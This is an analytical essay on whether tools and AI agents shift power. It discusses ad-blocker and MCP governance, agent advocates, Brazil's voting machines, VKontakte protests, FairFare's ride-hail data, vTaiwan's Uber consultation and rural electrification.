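From these histories, Gamba and colleagues derive three conditions for lasting contestation. The first is public observability, which means that outsiders can learn enough to judge the system without the company's cooperation. Anybody can see which server an ad comes from, but only YouTube knows what its recommender considered. The second is independent infrastructure, which lets people use that knowledge outside the company's control, as Firefox does for ad blockers. Infrastructure can lose this independence, as the Russian social network VKontakte did when it changed owners. The third is governance that permits challenge, which gives affected people a procedure for contesting a decision and perhaps reversing it. Copying EasyList is an informal way to do this, while the SEC's formal procedure includes public comment and court review.

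The governance condition is nearly circular, since we would expect people to be able to keep challenging a system whose rules let them. The other two conditions are more informative because we can check them before anyone knows how the dispute will end.

Gamba and colleagues studied only four cases, chosen to cover a range of outcomes. They also drew the conditions from the same histories they use them to explain, so the good fit does not show that the conditions would predict the outcome of a fifth case. They do say they would have to revise the account if people had easily reversed a company's control over several of these aspects at once, or if organised challenge had lasted somewhere without the conditions.

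Robo-advice comes fairly close to such a counterexample. Clients never had independent infrastructure, yet regulators forced the companies to disclose their criteria. Gamba and colleagues can answer that the companies soon regained much of their discretion. The American screenwriters are harder to fit into the theory, because they won their contract on AI without running the studios' systems or knowing how those systems worked. They were employees bargaining with a studio, not users of a tool, so the case may fall outside the theory's scope. Still, it suggests that bargaining power can partly make up for missing conditions. Meeting the conditions also seems to be insufficient without bargaining power, since the EasyList volunteers met all three at first but had nothing Google needed.

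### Could security and performance explain the changes?

The main rival explanation for Manifest V3 is that Google had good technical reasons. The old interface gave every extension, including malicious ones, broad power to read and alter web traffic. A browser can also apply prepared rules more efficiently than it can run an extension's own code. The volunteers' lists had problems too. About 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking requests went unused in typical browsing but still slowed devices, especially phones. Mistakes in the lists could last for weeks or months.

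Extension developers also disagree about how much Manifest V3 has reduced blocking in practice. Gamba and colleagues note that uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more than Chrome's enforcement of the Coalition's standards. That comparison makes Chrome look worse than it is, because Chrome users can still install a blocker that works within the new limits.

But depoliticization does not require bad motives. A Google engineer who cares only about security still decides what a very large number of people can block, and those people cannot appeal. Firefox and Brave show that a browser can preserve strong blocking, but they do not show that it can do so without giving up some security. If the security case is as strong as Google says, an open procedure might have produced much the same interface. The lack of an open procedure matters most where several designs were reasonable and Google's advertising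 business gave it a reason to prefer one of them.

For spam, the technical explanation is stronger. Providers faced opponents who kept changing their addresses and messages, and the old lists became outdated too quickly to stop them. Gamba and colleagues give little attention to a drawback of public observability, which is that a public account of how a filter works helps spammers as well as honest senders. AI agents will face fraud too, so some of their security checks may have to stay secret. Having an independent auditor inspect those checks might be better than publishing them.

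They also consider the argument that users chose the products they preferred. The argument is weak for recommender systems, because users never had meaningfully different ones to choose from. It is stronger for browsers, since Firefox is free and most people still don't use it. Perhaps they care little about ad blocking or have never heard of Manifest V3.

### The protocol underneath AI agents

AI agents already share some infrastructure, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a standard way for an agent to connect to outside services such as a calendar, a database or a shop. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted it within months. The specification defines what counts as a tool that an agent may use, which data can be exchanged, and with whose permission.

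The bookkeeper whose employer turned down her delegate might ask it to look for other jobs. Like most agents, the delegate runs on a provider's computers and can connect only to services the provider permits. If a good job site is not among them, she may never hear about an employer who would have paid her more. Her outside option is then worse, even if her delegate acts only in her interest. This is why Gamba and colleagues doubt that aligning agents with their users' values is enough.

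Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's top-level members, called Platinum, include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). Under its membership terms, a Platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a board seat, but none of the eight is available. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Approved non-profits, universities and public bodies can join for free as associates, but they get no vote or seat.

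In July 2026, everyone listed on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page worked for a company. Gamba and colleagues object that user organisations have no formal standing, that people harmed by a decision about the protocol cannot contest it, and that the board has no binding mandate to serve the public interest. They compare the foundation to the Coalition for Better Ads.

The comparison is too harsh in one respect. They write that membership tier decides the outcome of proposed changes to the protocol. But according to mcp.directory's guide *MCP Foundation 2026*, the board's role is strategic investment, and the protocol's maintainers kept their own hierarchy and procedure. Anybody can submit a proposal, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, adds in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026)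 that anyone can watch the meetings of the technical committee, which reviews new projects and has one representative from each Platinum member.

The companies also have influence over the maintainers, because they employ some of them. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, for example, is a core maintainer and a member of the board. An outsider can therefore read and join the discussion, but she has nowhere to appeal if the maintainers decide against her.

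The protocol does better than Chrome in some ways on the other conditions. Its licence is open, and anyone can run the software on their own computer. This gives people with the necessary skill real independence, though a modified version would be of little use if the main shops and banks accepted only the official one. Observability is poor where it matters most to the bookkeeper, because only the provider can read the full record of what a hosted agent did. Gamba and colleagues want outside parties, including public bodies, to be able to inspect those records. That would need strong privacy protection, since they would show where she had applied for work.

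They also worry about how quickly this happened. EasyList existed for five years before Acceptable Ads, and the shared spam lists for eight years before M3AAWG, but MCP had an industry foundation after about a year, before any community had formed to govern it. One could also see the early move as an improvement, because a single company had controlled the protocol until then.

### What has changed since August 2026

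The Agentic AI Foundation's board no longer consists only of companies. On 15 September the Gates Foundation became the first philanthropic member, and its adviser Matt Vasey joined the board, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*. The stated aim is to ensure that the standards account for low-income countries. An announcement of 22 October by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists the Gates Foundation as a Gold member and puts total membership at 305 organisations. Gold members normally share one elected seat, so it is unclear whether Vasey holds that seat or an additional one.

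Mozilla Corporation, the company behind Firefox, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined the Agentic AI Foundation as associates in the same quarter. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had already done so by May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Associates can join working groups on subjects such as security and online commerce, so these organisations can argue for users while the groups draft their proposals, but they have no vote.

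This weakens the claim that nobody on the board represents a public interest, but not the wider criticism. The Gates Foundation, which provided more than $8.4 billion in charitable support in 2025, can easily afford a Gold membership that most tenants' associations cannot. The foundation also has no particular duty to the bookkeeper, who would gain more from a procedure for contesting a harmful default, whoever sat on the board.

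Other standards organisations have already committed to putting users first. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, said in 2020 that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict. The W3C, the main web standards body, has ranked users above people who write web pages in its design principles since 2007. A similar rule at the Agentic AI Foundation would not guarantee that users' interests prevailed, but people could cite it in complaints. Waiting for regulators is riskier, because the EU's AI Act does not mention agentic systems, and the technical standards that could cover them are not due until 2027. By then, companies will have built many more products around the protocol, whatever its rules are.

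### Agents that work only for their users

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) is the most developed constructive reply. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar accept much of this diagnosis but still want to build agents. They distinguish platform agents, which serve the company that controls them, from agent advocates, which the user controls and which act only for her. A platform agent is like a matchmaker, who deals with both sides and may profit from either, while an agent advocate is like a lawyer, who represents one side.

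Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because large companies already have the users and the data and need a return on the billions they have invested in AI. An agent that someone has used for years will also serve her better than a new one, so leaving it would be harder than leaving a website.

An advocate, by contrast, could read a social network for its user and bring back the posts without the ads or the tracking. It could also run a group chat across rival messaging services, which would make any one of them easier to leave, and help organise users to act together. These proposals would give users better alternatives to accepting a platform's terms, so they answer the critics better than a delegate that only negotiates well.

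The hardest technical requirement is loyalty, which means that an agent reliably does what its user wants. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is far from solved. The table sorts their other requirements by who could meet them.

| Requirement | What engineers can do | What needs law or public money |
|---|---|---|
| Models independent of platforms | Train and release open models | Fund public models |
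| Affordable computing power | Make models run on a user's own device | Provide computing power until they can |
| Access to platforms | Build agents that can use ordinary websites | Stop platforms from blocking them |
| Freedom to change provider | Agree on a format for moving an agent's data | Give users a right to move it |
| Credentials for agents | Show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it | Make that person answer for harm |
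| Shared protocols and standards | Write and test them | Give affected people a way to challenge them |
| Clearinghouses for transactions between agents | Detect fraud and collusion | Make compensation enforceable |

The proposal is most vulnerable in its dependence on access to platforms. Kapoor and colleagues write that companies with good enough models could weaken the platforms by building advocates independently. They also expect platforms to restrict advocates however they can, and ask competition regulators to prevent this. The history of ad blockers supports that request. Blockers had considerable success without legal help, but suffered a setback when Google changed the interface they relied on. Agents are even more vulnerable to restrictions, because a blocker only has to ignore part of what a website sends, while an agent that buys a ticket or posts a message needs the website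 to accept its request.

Relying on other companies' models is risky for a similar reason. In 2025, the leading open models came from Chinese firms and from American companies such as Meta and Google. Kapoor and colleagues expect the American companies to prohibit agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, probably through the models' licences. The researchers therefore want democratic governments to develop public models.

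Kapoor and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law or regulate platforms strictly. Their own proposal also needs the US government's help, but a rule that platforms may not block a user's authorised agent would be much narrower than a general AI law. It resembles net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not discriminate between websites. Europe is a more promising place to start, since its Digital Markets Act already requires some interoperability from the largest platforms.

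A company that builds advocates could also become a platform later, as Kapoor and colleagues admit. Open models would make it easier for users to leave, but only those who noticed the change would do so. Gamba and colleagues propose a legal duty to users, like the one investment advisers have, with records of an agent's actions as evidence. Under such a duty, the bookkeeper could sue if her provider took money from employers to withhold better offers from her, instead of just looking for another provider.

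Ad blockers had many users, but Google still changed the extension interface they relied on, so builders may not be able to count on popularity to deter a platform from blocking their tools. Most ad blocker users had only installed a program, and few would have noticed the change or known whom to complain to. Advocates might do better if they told users when a platform had blocked a tool and helped them demand a right of access together.

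## Cases in which tools shifted power

Ad blockers got readers something that publishers had refused them, until Google changed the interface. Four other tools arguably shifted power: Brazil's voting machines, the Russian social network VKontakte, an American database of ride-hail fares, and a Taiwanese online consultation about Uber. In each case we need to know who got what from whom, how good the evidence is that the tool helped, who controlled the tool, what obliged the other side to give way, and whether the gain lasted.

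### Voting machines in Brazil

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. The ballots had only written instructions, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, a voter in the state of São Paulo had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and vote in four other races. Many people left the ballot blank or wrote something that matched no candidate, so their votes did not count.

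The electronic machine that replaced the paper ballot has a keypad like a telephone's. The voter types a candidate's number, sees that candidate's name, party and photograph, and then confirms the vote or starts again. If no candidate has that number, the machine displays a warning.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, could measure the effect of voting machines because they were scarce at first. In the 1998 election, the electoral authority gave them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters, and the rest used paper ballots. Towns just above and just below the threshold were much alike, and Fujiwara found no sudden difference in income, literacy or schooling there. If the share of valid votes jumps at the threshold, the machines are almost certainly the reason. Towns could not easily manipulate their registration numbers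 to qualify, because the authority announced the threshold in May 1998 and applied it to figures from 1996.

Just below the threshold, about 78% of votes were valid. The machines raised that share by about 12 percentage points without affecting turnout. There was no jump at the same threshold in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The gain was 15 to 18 points in municipalities with above-average illiteracy and 9 to 11 points in the others, so most of the newly counted voters were probably people with little schooling. Left-wing parties seem to have gained slightly, though that estimate is much less certain.

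It is harder to establish whether politicians then treated these voters better, because the election was for state governments and each state contained towns on both sides of the threshold. Fujiwara therefore compared states over time. Suppose 80% of one state's voters lived in municipalities above the threshold, and 30% of another's. In the first state, the machines would reach 80% of voters in 1998 and the other 20% in 2002. In the second, they would reach 30% in 1998 and the other 70% in 2002. If the machines affected spending, it should change faster in the first state after 1998, and the second state should catch up after 2002. Few other influences on state budgets would follow that timing.

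Health spending followed this pattern. Poorer Brazilians relied on public health care, while many richer ones used private doctors. The estimates imply that moving a whole state from paper ballots to voting machines raised health care's share of the budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with a low birthweight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. Fujiwara found no clear effect on more educated mothers.

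The evidence for these later steps is weaker than for the jump in valid votes, because Brazil has only 27 states and the estimate for prenatal visits is imprecise. The extra health money also came out of other spending, mainly administration and planning, and Fujiwara could not tell whether the public lost anything useful as a result.

Still, this shift of power meets a demanding standard. Less educated voters got more of what they wanted from politicians who had been able to ignore them, without any change in the law on who could vote. Like the agent that could file the cleaner's wage claim for $10, the voting machine helped people use a right they already had. It also narrowed the gap between them and educated voters, who had mostly been casting valid votes already and still had only one vote each.

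An independent branch of the federal judiciary controlled the machines, and election law made the result binding, since valid votes decide who gets the seats. Every Brazilian polling station has had to use voting machines since 2000, according to Democracy Technologies' *How E-Voting Can Boost Political Responsiveness*. *Free or fair elections?*, another study of the switch to voting machines, finds that they reduced fraud during the count but made illegal repeat voting relatively more attractive.

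The electoral authority wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply. Nobody had set out to empower the poor, and the machine's head designer called the drop in uncounted votes "a surprise".

### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

In December 2011, many Russians believed that the government had rigged the parliamentary election. On the first weekend after the vote, people protested in 133 of the 625 cities covered by *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020). Many of the protesters used VKontakte (VK), the country's most popular social network.

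Cities with many VK users may also have been richer, younger or more political than cities with few, so comparing their protests would not isolate VK's effect. To address this, Enikolopov and colleagues used the network's early history. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students' friends and relatives back home were then more likely to join, and their home cities stayed ahead in VK use for years.

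Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's five-year cohort had more VK users in 2011, while cities that sent more students several years earlier or later did not. The researchers compared cities by how many students they sent in Durov's cohort, controlling for the numbers in the older and younger cohorts. The method assumes that a city's politics did not affect whether it sent unusually many students in those particular years. In support of this, cities with more VK users in 2011 had not protested more in the late Soviet period, around 2000 or in 2005, and had not voted differently before VK existed.

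A city with 10% more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest, which would raise an average city's chance from about 21% to about 26%. It also had 19% more protesters. Readers who need exact figures can check these against the later *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made it easier for people who were already angry to organise. It does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government. Where VK had more users, the government's vote share was higher, and people surveyed weeks before the election were less likely to say they were ready to protest. The effect on protests grew with city size. Protests were also rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, although both networks were full of news about the fraud. The finding fits the amplification thesis and suggests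 that tools for coordination may do more for the weaker side than tools that inform it.

The protesters could now fill a square, but the government let the election result stand, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency the following March. The government did relax the rules on registering parties and bring back elections for regional governors, with restrictions on who could run. Later in 2012 it sharply raised the fines for unauthorised protest. The study measures protests, not the government's response to them, so it doesn't show whether VK contributed to the reforms or the higher fines.

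VK's political usefulness also depended heavily on who owned it. During the protests, the FSB, Russia's security service, asked the company to shut down opposition groups, and Durov publicly refused. In 2013 his co-founders sold their shares to an investment fund. He sold his own in January 2014, lost his job as chief executive that spring and left the country, saying he had also refused to hand over data on the organisers of protests in Ukraine. By autumn the internet company Mail.ru owned all of VK. In late 2021 control passed to companies linked to the state gas firm Gazprom, and the son of a senior Kremlin official became chief executive.

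People could still find each other on VK, where the authorities could also find them. Russian courts have convicted people for what they posted or shared there, and in January 2021 VK blocked pages announcing rallies for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after prosecutors demanded it. The result about Facebook shows a further problem for anyone designing such a tool. Protesters did best when everyone was on the same network, but this also gives the network's owner the most control. Networks that could exchange messages might let protesters reach each other without all depending on one owner, if the networks' owners allowed it.

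In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gives another reason why a large protest may achieve little. She argues that the tedious work of organising used to build abilities that a movement needed later. The civil rights activists who boycotted segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, had to run a car pool for over a year. By arranging drivers, managing money and settling disputes, they learned to trust each other and make decisions together. A government that saw a large march in 1963 could infer that such an organisation was behind it. A crowd that gathers through social media within days may be just as large, but it has often skipped this work, so it has nobody who can negotiate or change tactics when the government waits or offers half of what the protesters want.

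Tufekci argues that the size of digital protests is a poorer guide to their strength than it used to be, not that they always fail. Her argument fits Russia in 2011 fairly well, but better organisation might not have been enough there, because even a well-organised movement needs a government that has something to lose by refusing its demands. Navalny later built a network of regional offices, and in 2021 a Moscow court banned it as extremist.

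Her argument is also a problem for AI tools that promise instant coalitions. If software settles demands instantly, the group's members never learn whom they can rely on. A developer could conceivably design a tool that leaves some of that work to people, but the tools that sell best will probably be those that save the most effort.

### FairFare and Colorado's pay law

The drivers who used FairFare were already organised before the tool existed. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe building the tool with a Colorado union of ride-hail drivers. The union had tried and failed to get a transparency law through the state legislature in 2023. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data, while the union had screenshots and anecdotes.

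An organiser suggested measuring the take rate, the share of the fare that the company keeps. That requires knowing what the passenger paid and what the driver received for the same ride. The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car, which passengers would scan to report their fare. Drivers rejected the idea because Uber could remove them from the app if a passenger complained. The final version asks a driver to log in through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records. FairFare then collects the driver's past rides, calculates the take rate for each and adds them to a pool. The researchers turned the pooled data into slides for the union.

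The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts provided data on 76,625 Uber rides between January 2017 and November 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. These averages probably slightly overstate what Uber earned, because the researchers dropped rides on which it lost money. Some of the rides took place after the law passed.

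Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-075 in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hail companies to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. It also gave drivers more time to consider offers and a clearer procedure when a company removes them from its app. It does not set a minimum wage or limit the share of fares that companies keep.

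It is hard to say how much of this was FairFare's doing. Calacci and colleagues write in their conclusion that its data "directly influenced" the language of the law, but they acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot trace any phrase in the law to the data. Their evaluation rests on one 45-minute interview with two of the union's officers. The officers were glad to have the figures and felt better prepared for negotiations. They also planned to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was a part-time organiser for the union, and the researchers warn that this relationship may have made the answers too favourable.

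The most plausible account is that FairFare gave the negotiators numbers that the companies could not dismiss as a few bad screenshots, and the organisers did nearly everything else. They chose the question, persuaded wary drivers to sign up and negotiated the bill's text. The state's main union federation also testified for the bill at a House committee hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-075* (2024). Westword, a Denver newspaper, credits the law to years of advocacy led by Colorado Independent Drivers United and other gig workers.

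Some of the data did not help the union's case. Drivers guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares, but the real figure for them was about 33%. That was still more than the 21% they considered fair, but it was weaker evidence against Uber than their guess would have been. The organisers thought single rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more were better evidence, and they did not report using the averages in their public campaign. Accurate results can disappoint the people a tool was built for, which is a good reason to trust the tool but may also be why they use it less.

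The drivers did get information that Uber had previously kept from them. Uber had helped draft the law, but sued three weeks before the main provisions took effect, claiming that compulsory disclosure violated its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block the provisions, according to The Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). Uber dropped the case in November 2025 after reaching an agreement with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). The department updated its guidance three days after the court filing, and its *INFO #23B* (2025) still required companies to give drivers information after each ride.

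The lawsuit suggests that Uber expected disclosure to hurt it. One possible reason, offered in OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements*, is that drivers might win much more with sympathetic passengers and better information than with a union alone. So far this is a hope. A driver who learns that Uber kept half of a fare can complain more precisely but still cannot make Uber take a smaller share.

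The law may matter more for its effect on the drivers' organisation. According to Plural's summary of the act, *Transportation Network Company Transparency* (2024), the companies must fund a certified group that supports drivers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) requires this group to be a non-profit or labour organisation led by its members. If the money arrives reliably, drivers will have someone to use the figures on their behalf.

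It also makes drivers less dependent on FairFare, which works only as long as Argyle can retrieve the records. A company could have cut off that access, and the tool covered only Uber because Lyft's passenger prices were not available through Argyle. Each driver can now calculate the take rate from two numbers on a screen, and the companies have had to file reports with the state twice a year since August 2026, under a timetable in the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *INFO #23* (2024). The union used FairFare to help win these legal requirements.

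### vTaiwan and the Uber consultation

Taiwan's experiment in online consultation also began with an organised movement. In March 2014, students and other activists occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. The agreement has never been ratified. The ruling party lost badly in local elections that November. A few weeks later, a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a meeting of the volunteer programmers' group g0v and asked for help creating a way for the public to discuss new laws. The result was vTaiwan, which volunteers ran with officials' cooperation.

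vTaiwan is best known for its 2015 consultation on Uber, which was using drivers without professional licences and had infuriated taxi drivers. For several weeks, anyone could join an online discussion on Polis. Participants on Polis write short statements, and others can agree, disagree or pass but cannot reply, which leaves little opportunity for insults. The program groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group, so people have a reason to write something the other side could accept.

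Well over a thousand participants at first divided into supporters of Uber and supporters of taxis. They came to agree on several points, including that drivers should have proper insurance and licences. Many supported a statement that the government should use Uber's arrival to push taxi companies to offer better service. Officials, taxi associations and Uber's representatives then discussed the results at a meeting that the public could watch online.

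In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that customers could book through an app. The cars did not have to be yellow, but their drivers needed a professional licence. These rules were close to what participants had agreed on, but they did not oblige Uber to join, and Uber carried on as before. The legislature then raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, roughly $800,000. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and came back two months later through car rental companies. It moved into the new taxi category only in 2019, after the government had restricted the rental arrangement too.

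Uber gave way to the fines and the later regulations. The consultation may have made these easier to adopt, because officials could show that Uber's own supporters wanted licensed drivers and insurance. But Denmark, without using Polis, imposed taxi requirements in 2017 that led Uber to leave. Taiwan might well have regulated Uber without the consultation, perhaps with less public support or without allowing app-based taxis.

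It is even less clear how much power Taiwan's citizens gained over their own government. Officials had promised to listen and explain themselves, but not to adopt what participants wanted. By 2018, people involved with vTaiwan counted 26 consultations and said that about 80% had led to some government action. This rate is high, but agencies had to agree to take part, and they had little reason to do so on questions where they did not intend to act. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped start vTaiwan, complained that it had no power to make the government act.

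After that, vTaiwan's influence faded. Its volunteers had limited time, and the government was developing its own platform, Join, where it must officially answer any petition with 5,000 signatures. That is a firmer promise than it made to vTaiwan, though the answer can be no. In 2023, vTaiwan's volunteers worked with the British think tank Chatham House on a project about AI governance, funded by a grant from OpenAI. This time a company, rather than the government, could ignore the results. Audrey Tang, who had helped build vTaiwan before joining the government, left office in May 2024. The Uber case, now more than ten years old, is still the standard example of vTaiwan's influence.

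Nobody took vTaiwan away from its users the way new owners took VK. Polis, the software vTaiwan used, is open source, so volunteers could run their own copy, and participants could inspect the results. Of the conditions Gamba and colleagues propose for lasting contestation, vTaiwan did well on observability and independent infrastructure. But it had no way to force officials to change a decision.

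### The four cases compared

| | Brazil's voting machines | VKontakte | FairFare | vTaiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained what | Less educated voters got their votes counted and more public health care | Protesters gathered in more places and larger numbers | Drivers can see how the company divides each fare | The public got licensed, app-based taxis, which Uber later joined |
| Evidence that the tool helped | Very strong for votes, good for health spending | Strong for protests, none for concessions | An interview with two organisers | The order of events |
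| Who controlled the tool | An independent electoral court | Its founder, then owners close to the state | Researchers, who relied on Argyle for data | Volunteers, with officials' cooperation |
| What bound the other side | Election law | Nothing | A state law | Taxi regulations and fines |
| Did it last? | Yes, for over 25 years | No, the authorities gained more control over VK | Yes so far, despite a lawsuit | The regulations outlasted the consultation's influence |

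The evidence is strongest for two tools that were not designed to empower anyone. Brazilian officials introduced electronic voting to speed up the count, and Durov built VK as a social network for students. The evidence is much weaker for FairFare and vTaiwan, which were built to give the public more influence. This is partly because economists can compare hundreds of cities, while Colorado passed only one law. Builders who cite the best evidence that tools shift power are therefore citing side effects, though this doesn't show that deliberate efforts work less well.

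### Why successful tools can mislead

These cases are all well known because they led to change. If Colorado's bill had failed again in 2024, far fewer people would have heard of FairFare, although the software would have been just as good. Calacci and colleagues mention several less successful projects. In London, the Worker Info Exchange tried to pool data that drivers had a legal right to request, but the companies did not comply. In California, Rideshare Drivers United analysed 12,000 rides and found that drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses, far below what the companies had promised when they campaigned for the ballot measure Proposition 22. The study may have helped drivers in other states, but Proposition 22 is still law in California.

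People also tend to overstate successes when they retell them. A 2017 post about Fujiwara's study on the blog From Poverty to Power was titled *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending*. Fujiwara's main results are about prenatal visits and birthweight. Fewer underweight babies may well mean fewer deaths, but that is a further inference.

A more serious difficulty is that a tool's users differ from non-users. Suppose there are 1,000 campaigns, of which 200 are well organised. Half of the well-organised campaigns win, as do 5% of the others. Someone then releases a tool that has no effect. Well-organised campaigns are keen to try new things, so 160 of them adopt it, along with 80 of the rest. Of the 240 adopters, 84 win (35%), compared with 56 of the 760 other campaigns (about 7%), so the tool appears to make victory nearly five times as likely.

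The Brazilian and Russian studies largely avoid this problem, because a population threshold and the home towns of Durov's fellow students determined where the tool was used more. Nothing similar separates the effect of FairFare from that of the union, or the effect of Polis from that of the movement that had occupied the legislature. Colorado's failed 2023 bill can be compared with the successful 2024 one, but by the second attempt the organisers had another year's experience and legislators had already heard the arguments once.

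Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Three other unions were interested in using FairFare but had no law in mind. If they had the same data and got nothing from the companies or the state, that would suggest the campaign made the difference. A group that helps unions with software could also offer it to a random half of applicants and record what every applicant demanded and obtained. The other half would wait a year, which is a smaller loss if nobody yet knows whether the tool works.

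### What this does to the critique

Brazil's introduction of voting machines is a counterexample to the claim that tools add next to nothing until law or ownership changes. Neither the right to vote nor the ownership of hospitals changed, yet people with little schooling got better care. A critic could reply that introducing the machines was itself an institutional reform, since only the state could order it. That objection has some merit, but if every tool a government adopts counts as a reform, the claim that tools need reform is true by definition and is no help in deciding which tools to build.

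The cases also suggest that a tool does not always do more for those who are already strong. The voting machine helped weaker citizens most because each voter had only one vote, whatever their education or wealth, which limited what anyone could gain from it. No such rule limits what people can gain from a forecasting system they can use without restriction.

The Colorado case is evidence against the charge that tools distract from reform, because the union wanted the tool in order to win a law. Taiwan is harder to judge. Activists who had occupied the parliament spent some of the following years running consultations that officials could ignore, and they might have won more by other means. But many of them also went into party politics during that time, so the software can't have taken up all their energy.

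These cases support the critics' view that a binding rule is needed, since better information alone did not make a powerful party give way in any of them. Brazil's voters had election law, and Colorado's drivers got a statute. Taiwan's agreement affected Uber once fines backed it. The Russian protesters had no rule they could enforce, and they lost the platform as well.

The four cases cannot show whether these tools would work on institutions that no longer need people, which is the important question for gradual disempowerment. Brazilian politicians responded to newly counted votes because votes decided whether they kept their jobs. Uber needed Colorado's drivers and permission to operate there. A machine that counted every vote perfectly would achieve much less if elections stopped controlling what governments do.

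For now, the Brazilian case suggests that builders should look for rights that people have but cannot use. Many people do not claim benefits they are owed or appeal against decisions that a court would overturn, often because the forms are too difficult. AI systems that can read the rules and write the appeal are well suited to helping them, and the law already requires the other side to answer. But governments can respond by narrowing the rights themselves, especially if claims become expensive. Brazil's machines may have met little resistance partly because hardly anyone foresaw whom they would help. Builders lose that advantage when they announce that their tool will shift power.

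## Ownership and institutional reform, held to the same test

Critics who think empowerment tools don't shift power usually want to change who owns AI or what the law requires of its owners. These remedies need testing too. A government has to create a public wealth fund before it can help anyone, and laws help only if someone enforces them. To address gradual disempowerment, a remedy would also have to meet the harder requirement of continuing to work once companies and governments no longer needed most people's labour.

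### How American farms got electricity

The critics' best historical case is probably the electrification of American farms. By 1915 engineers could send power as far as 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the US Rural Electrification Administration's history of its own work. Twenty years later, about nine farms in ten still had no power from the grid. The companies that would extend service usually charged a farmer $2,000 to $3,000 per mile of line, then charged him more for electricity than people in town paid.

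The companies said farmers could not afford electricity. Morris Cooke, an engineer who advised New York's power authority, had a small staff add up the cost of labour and materials from scratch. In 1933 they reported that a mile of line could cost $300 to $1,500 less than the companies claimed. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 and made Cooke its head.

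A committee of power companies promptly offered to take the agency's entire first budget of $100 million. It told Cooke that very few farms that needed electricity for major operations were without it, though 89% of all farms had none. Cooke declined, saying he had sound projects from public bodies and farm cooperatives to fund. In 1936 Congress passed a law giving preference to public and non-profit borrowers.

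*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that customer-owned cooperatives got 90% of the money. They could borrow for 25 years at about 3%, when similar loans cost about 6%. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for some 800 customers. Joining cost $5, and local volunteers went from farm to farm collecting the fees and asking permission to cross people's land. When one cooperative told a Georgia farmer that he lived too far from its line and would have to pay $165 for an extension, he moved his house for $50 instead.

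| Year | Share of US farms with electricity |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% |
| 1930 | 10% |
| 1935 | 10.9% |
| 1950 | over 90% |
| 1960 | almost 97% |

The 1935 figure is the agency's own, the 1960 figure comes from Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*, and the others are from Kitchens and Fishback. By 1940 the loans had paid for more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity.

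Kitchens and Fishback estimated the loans' effect on farming by comparing changes within counties over time. They adjusted for distance from the existing grid because the agency preferred projects close to it. The loans raised crop output and helped prevent declines in the number of farms and the value of farmland, but did little for the rest of the local economy. The researchers found no such pattern in the 1920s, before the loans began, so the agency had probably not just picked counties that were already doing better. The low interest rate was worth 18% to 26% of the loans' value when the agency made them. Almost all the borrowers repaid, and in 1960 less than 1% of the loans were more than 30 days behind.

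This shifted power from the companies to farmers, who got electricity on terms the companies had refused them, and kept it. The companies resisted. Their representatives came to early meetings to ask alarming questions about debt, although a member risked only his $5. After a cooperative formed, companies sometimes built "spite lines" almost overnight through the best part of its planned territory.

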